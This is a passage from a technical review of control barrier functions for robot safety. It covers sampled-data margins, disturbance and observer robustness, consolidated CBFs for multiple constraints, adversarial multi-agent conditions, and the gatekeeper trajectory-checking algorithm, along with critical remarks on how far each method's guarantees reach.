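Breeden and colleagues calculated the margins for a unicycle avoiding a round obstacle with a radius of 10 units. They also included two improved versions of the earlier approach. One bounds how far the state can move by its maximum speed times T, and the other directly calculates the largest possible change in the CBF condition.

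| Method | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier exponential bound | 1.2 × 10^42 | 420 | 0.010 |
| Maximum speed times T | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Largest change in the condition | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| New condition | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

The earlier bound is useless at T = 0.1 because its margin is 1.2 × 10^42, but replacing the exponential with a linear bound reduces the margin to 0.54. Compared with the better of the two improved versions, the new condition's margin is about 40 times smaller at T = 0.1 and about 400 times smaller at T = 0.01.

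In one simulation at T = 0.1, the unicycle had to pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide between two obstacles. It got through with the new condition, whether the controller recalculated η at every step or used a single worst-case value. It stopped before the gap with the best of the other methods. Recalculating η took 0.018 seconds per step, which fits within the sampling time but would be too slow at T = 0.01. Computing the single value in advance took less than a minute.

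The second test involved a machine with momentum, a spacecraft that had to turn an instrument toward a target without pointing it too close to an object such as the sun. The controller set the spacecraft's angular acceleration. At T = 0.1, the margin was 9.8 with the earlier bound, 0.81 with the better of the improved versions and again 0.013 with the new condition. With the earlier bound, the spacecraft eventually turned away from its target.

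Breeden's dissertation extends the new condition to systems with disturbances and to constraints of relative degree two, with spacecraft orientation as the main application. It also covers thrusters that fire in short impulses separated by a minimum time. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) also deals with robustness under sampled control.

The bird's eye CBF did not yet support sampled controllers when Breeden and Panagou introduced it. In their satellite test, the satellite and the debris get about 1.4 km closer in a tenth of a second, which is more than the distance they have to keep between them.

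## Uncertainty, multiple constraints and other agents

Most of the controllers so far assume that the machine's exact state is known and that there is a single safety constraint. Real robots have imperfect sensors, face several constraints at once and share space with other agents that may not cooperate. Garg and colleagues present methods for all of these problems, but some of the proofs again assume that actuators have no limits.

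### Disturbances

Wind or an ocean current adds an unknown term d to the model, so dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d. Garg and colleagues assume that the designer knows the largest possible size D of this term. If the gradient of h is never longer than l, the disturbance can lower dh/dt by at most lD. To make up for this, the controller must satisfy

∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)) + lD

Suppose the velocity-controlled robot from the wall example drifts at up to 0.5 in either direction. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≥ 0.5 − p. If the desired velocity always points at the wall, the robot ends up at p = 0 when the drift pushes it toward the wall, at 0.5 when there is no drift and at 1 when the drift pushes it away. With α(h) = 5h, these distances become 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which designers can use to tune how close the machine gets to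 the boundary. They have used it for spacecraft docking.

The full margin is necessary only at the boundary. Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, multiply the margin by a factor κ(h) that equals 1 when h = 0 and never increases with h. One of their examples is κ(h) = 2/(1 + e^h). With α(h) = h, this lowers the margin at p = 2 from 0.5 to 0.12, so the robot may approach at 1.88 instead of 1.5.

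### Acting on an estimate of the state

Sensors rarely measure the whole state. An observer is an algorithm that estimates the rest, such as a robot's velocity from a series of positions. A controller that treats the estimate as exact can be unsafe even if it would be safe with the true state. Agrawal and Panagou simulated a system with acceleration input whose sensor measured only position. An ordinary CBF controller took the system past its position limit, even without noise or disturbances.

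If the estimate x̂ is never off by more than ε, the true value of h is at least h(x̂) − lε. The simplest remedy is to keep this lower bound nonnegative, which for the robot means treating the wall as if it were closer by ε. Agrawal and Panagou refine this for observers whose error has a known bound M(t) that shrinks over time. They define H = h(x̂) − lM(t) and require

d[h(x̂)]/dt ≥ −α(H) + l(dM/dt)

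Since dM/dt is never positive, the condition is easier to meet when the observer converges quickly. If α(h) = kh and M shrinks at a relative rate of at least k, applying the ordinary CBF condition to the estimate is enough. The controller then doesn't need the value of M, although the system must still start with h(x̂) larger than lM. This works only if the error bound decays to zero, which lasting disturbances prevent.

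The review presents a more general method, which needs only a set P that always contains the true state. The controller may use only an input that satisfies the CBF condition, including the disturbance margin, at every state in P. For the robot with acceleration input, the earlier condition u ≥ −2v − p requires u ≥ 0 at p = 2 and v = −1. If the estimates of p and v can each be off by 0.1, the worst case is p = 1.9 and v = −1.1, and the robot must brake with u ≥ 0.3.

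For other systems, there may be no input that is safe for every state in P. Agrawal and Panagou avoid this problem in their QP by assuming that each input changes h in the same direction throughout P, so the direction in which to adjust each input is the same for every state in P. Their proof that the QP has a solution also assumes unlimited inputs.

They tested the method on a small quadrotor, a Crazyflie 2.0, which had to follow a figure of eight without hitting a physical barrier at x = 0.5 m. A tracking controller computed the desired acceleration, and a quadratic program filtered it. With the ordinary CBF condition, the quadrotor slowed down near the barrier but still crashed into it, whereas with the new condition it stayed safe.

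But the theorem does not cover this flight, because it requires a set that always contains the true state. In a simulation of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, Agrawal and Panagou calculated such a set from known bounds on the disturbances and sensor errors. In the flight test, they used a standard extended Kalman filter, which assumes random noise and approximates the model as linear around the current estimate. They assumed that the true state lay within the filter's 99.8% confidence interval. Even if the filter's statistics are right, the state is outside that interval 0.2% of the time. The review calls the filter a bounded-error observer without mentioning the confidence interval.

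Agrawal and Panagou also used hovering flight to estimate the size of the disturbances, and hovering may be calmer than flight along a curve. The experiment shows that allowing for estimation errors can prevent a crash, but they report no repeated trials, so it does not show how often the method would fail.

### Several constraints at once

A controller may be able to satisfy each constraint separately but not all of them at once. Suppose the drifting robot is in a corridor 0.8 units wide. With α(h) = h, one wall requires u ≥ 0.5 − p and the other requires u ≤ 0.3 − p, so no input satisfies both. With α(h) = 2h, the conditions become u ≥ 0.5 − 2p and u ≤ 1.1 − 2p, which are compatible.

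Black and Panagou (2022), in *Adaptation for Validation of a Consolidated Control Barrier Function based Control Synthesis*, replace the separate conditions with one. They combine the constraint functions h_1, h_2, ... into a consolidated CBF, for which their main example is

H = 1 − Σ exp(−k_s h_s)

where each k_s is a positive gain. If any h_s is zero, its exponential equals 1 and the others are positive, so H is negative. Keeping H ≥ 0 therefore keeps every h_s positive.

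The price is conservatism. If ten constraints have the same value h and the same gain k, then H ≥ 0 requires 10e^(−kh) ≤ 1, or

h ≥ ln(10)/k

This is about 2.3 for k = 1 and 0.23 for k = 10. The system can come closer to one boundary if it is far from the others. For instance, with two constraints and gains of 1, one h can fall to 0.1 if the other is at least 2.35.

Higher gains reduce the conservatism, but the robot may be unable to influence the combined function H. When the gains are equal and the robot is midway between two corridor walls, moving away from one wall brings it closer to the other, and the two effects on H cancel. If one wall is moving inward, H falls at the same rate whatever the robot does, so the CBF condition may be impossible to satisfy.

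Unequal gains would generally break this tie, so Black and Panagou adjust the gains during operation. A second QP chooses each gain's rate of change, keeping it as close as possible to a preferred rate. The QP also keeps every gain above a minimum and applies a CBF condition to a measure of how far the input is from losing its effect on H. In this condition, the gains' rates of change take the place of u in an ordinary CBF condition.

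The theorem assumes unlimited inputs, so that an input with any effect on H, however small, can be made large enough to satisfy the condition for H. It also assumes that the input affects H at the start and that at least one constraint function always responds to the input. The review adds the requirement that the QP for the gains be feasible, which is missing from the 2022 theorem. That QP needs a derivative that Black and Panagou approximated numerically because they knew of no formula for it.

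They simulated three robots in a warehouse, where a passageway crossed a narrow corridor. Six other agents, which could represent people walking, used the passageway in pairs and did not react to the robots. The robots did not communicate with one another. Each had ten constraints, which required it to obey a speed limit, stay within the corridor walls and avoid colliding with the other two robots and the six agents. All the gains started at 1. The robots reached their goals without violating any constraint.

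The theorem does not cover the controller in this simulation either. Since each robot controlled only its own motion, its QP included an allowance for the worst effect the others could have on H. That allowance is infinite if the others have unlimited inputs, so Black and Panagou limited those inputs in the simulation. In a laboratory test, a rover steered around a parked rover, avoided another that suddenly drove across its path, and reached its goal. Black and Panagou did not compare their controller with any other in either test, and they left guarantees under input limits to future work.

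Most CBF theorems also require the input to vary smoothly with the state, which is hard to prove for the solution of a QP. Garg and colleagues report their earlier result that allows inputs to jump. For a single constraint, at every point of the boundary, some allowed input must make h strictly increase, and the controller must keep a small distance from the edge of the set of safe inputs. With several constraints, the boundaries must also meet in a suitable way, which rules out, for example, two safe sets that touch at only one point. The guarantee holds only while the state stays in a specified region.

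### Hostile agents

The six agents in the warehouse ignored the robots but did not try to hit them. *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2021) considers agents that try to make the group unsafe. It uses a single h that depends on the states of all the agents, so dh/dt is a sum of one contribution from each. Earlier work on CBFs for groups relied on every agent to help keep this sum high enough.

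Usevitch and Panagou instead assume that each hostile agent chooses the allowed input that lowers h fastest. For functions of relative degree one, the normal agents must satisfy

(sum of normal contributions) + (sum of worst hostile contributions) ≥ −α(h) + η

where η is a margin for disturbances and for changes between samples. A small linear optimization finds each worst contribution from the agent's model and input limits. The guarantee then holds for anything a hostile agent does within those limits, because no other input can lower h faster.

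For example, suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 flees along a line from a pursuer with a top speed of 0.8. Let h be the distance between them and α(h) = h, and ignore η. The robot must flee at a speed of at least 0.8 − h, which it can do. If the pursuer can reach 1.2, the robot cannot satisfy the condition once the distance falls below 0.2.

The agents can measure the state and update their inputs at different times. Each normal agent broadcasts its input whenever the input changes, and the others use the latest value they have received, so each agent can solve a QP for its own input alone. The margin η grows with the longest possible time between an agent's samples, including clock errors and delays. Its formula contains an exponential, like the older single-agent bound that was useless at a sampling time of 0.1 seconds, but here the designer can choose the constant in the exponent. When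 this constant is very small, the bound on how far the state can move between samples is roughly the maximum speed multiplied by the elapsed time.

The normal agents must know which agents are hostile. Usevitch and Panagou assume they do and leave identifying the hostile ones to other work. Treating a cooperative agent as hostile only makes the condition stricter. The opposite mistake removes the guarantee, because the normal agents then rely on the input a hostile agent broadcasts. The review cites later work by Panagou's group that uses these CBFs to detect hostile agents and limit their effects.

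Usevitch and Panagou also do not settle when the normal agents have a safe input. They give a partial answer using a simpler rule, in which every normal agent tries as hard as it can to raise h whenever the state is near the boundary. They prove that this rule is safe if their combined effort outweighs the worst hostile contributions and the margins everywhere in that region, and if the system starts farther inside the safe set.

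The main condition extends to higher relative degrees through a chain of functions like the one for a single robot. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) gives guarantees against hostile agents for CBFs that use a matrix instead of the single number h, and these guarantees also cover high relative degree.

### Open problems and gatekeeper

Garg and colleagues name three general open problems, one of which is scaling the methods to many agents without making them more conservative. With the consolidated CBF, going from 10 to 100 equal constraints at the same gain k doubles the minimum value that each h must keep, from 2.3/k to 4.6/k. Each additional hostile agent also adds a worst-case contribution that the normal agents have to offset.

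Another direction is adapting during operation to unknown nonlinear disturbances, since the robust conditions above need a known bound. The last is finding a systematic way to define CBFs that guide learning and exploration while certifying that they are safe. The authors cite some of their recent work in these directions, including learned CBFs for large groups, controllers that identify a nonlinear model from data, and safe exploration of unknown environments.

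In the review, Panagou and her co-authors describe using several CBFs at once under input limits as an open problem and the existing methods as preliminary. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) addresses multiple constraints under input limits without using a CBF. Its algorithm, gatekeeper, sits between the planner and the controller and checks whole trajectories.

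Like Safari and Hoagg's method, it needs a backup set with a known controller. At each planning update, the algorithm does the following:

1. Take the planner's desired trajectory, which may be unsafe.
2. For a range of switching times, simulate following that trajectory until the switch and then following a backup trajectory into the backup set.
3. Discard every candidate that violates a constraint on the way.
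4. Commit to the remaining candidate with the lowest cost, or keep the previous committed trajectory if none remains.

For the robot with acceleration input, the backup set can be all states in which it is stationary on the safe side of the wall, and the backup trajectory is full braking. If the robot is at p = 6 and the desired trajectory continues toward the wall at speed 2, the robot needs 2 units of distance to stop, so the latest safe switching time is 2 seconds. An update before then may provide a new desired trajectory and allow a later switch.

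A system that starts with a valid committed trajectory always has one, because it can continue with the old one. Adding constraints means more checks on each candidate, but the algorithm still searches over only one number, the switching time. Agrawal and Panagou also bound how much worse the chosen trajectory can be than the best possible one. The bound is the penalty for departing from the desired trajectory after the switch, and the computer can calculate this bound during operation.

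The version of gatekeeper published in 2024 followed the desired trajectory for as long as possible. The 2025 version allows other cost functions.

Agrawal and Panagou tested it on a simulated formation of three aircraft, a leader and two followers, among 24 zones in which weapons could engage them. The boundaries of the zones depended on an aircraft's heading as well as its position. The aircraft could not stop because their speed had to stay between 0.8 and 1.0. A planner computed a safe path for the leader in advance, and the followers were to fly beside the leader. The leader's path served as the backup set, since a follower that joins it can stay safe by repeating the leader's inputs.

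| Method | Entered a forbidden zone | Total computation time |
|---|---|---|
| CBF controller | Yes | 9.49 s |
| Nonlinear trajectory optimization | Yes | 302.65 s |
| gatekeeper | No | 3.61 s |

With gatekeeper, the aircraft stayed about as close to their desired paths as they did with trajectory optimization. The CBF controller caused larger deviations. It even moved the leader off its safe path, because that path approached some zones faster than the CBF condition allowed.

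The comparison is weak evidence of how valid CBFs would perform, because Agrawal and Panagou used the zone functions directly, without showing that these were CBFs under the speed limits. They also relaxed the safety constraints whenever the QP had no solution. The computation times exclude the roughly 13 seconds it took to plan the leader's path, which only gatekeeper relied on as a safe retreat.

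The guarantee therefore requires a backup set and a controller for it, which were easy to find here because a safe path already existed. The 2025 paper also does not account for disturbances, which the 2024 version handled, or for collisions between the aircraft. Collisions matter in this example because both followers retreat to the same path. Agrawal and Panagou leave collision avoidance within the group, over a distributed communication network, to future work.
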